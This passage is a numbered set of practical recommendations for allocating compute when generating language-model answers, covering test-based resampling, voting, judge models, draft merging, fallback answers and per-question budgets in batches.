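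3. If reliable tests exist, generate answers until one passes or the budget runs out. With incomplete tests, keep the number of attempts moderate and return the answer that passes the most tests.
4. If there are no tests but final answers are easy to compare, start with a small vote. Try a judge on the same answers, and keep it only if the gain justifies its cost. For prose, try having the model merge a few drafts.
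5. Make sure that a failed judging or revision call returns an answer the system already has. This doesn't work for agents whose actions have changed the environment, so test reviews and plans on complete runs before using them.
6. If many questions arrive together and the scorer is reliable, stop work on each one once an answer passes and spend the savings on the rest. Limit the attempts per question, since some will be beyond the model.

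The measurements need repeating when the model, the scorer, the prices or the kind of question changes. For only a few questions, even the first step can cost more than it saves, and a single answer from a strong model is the simplest choice.
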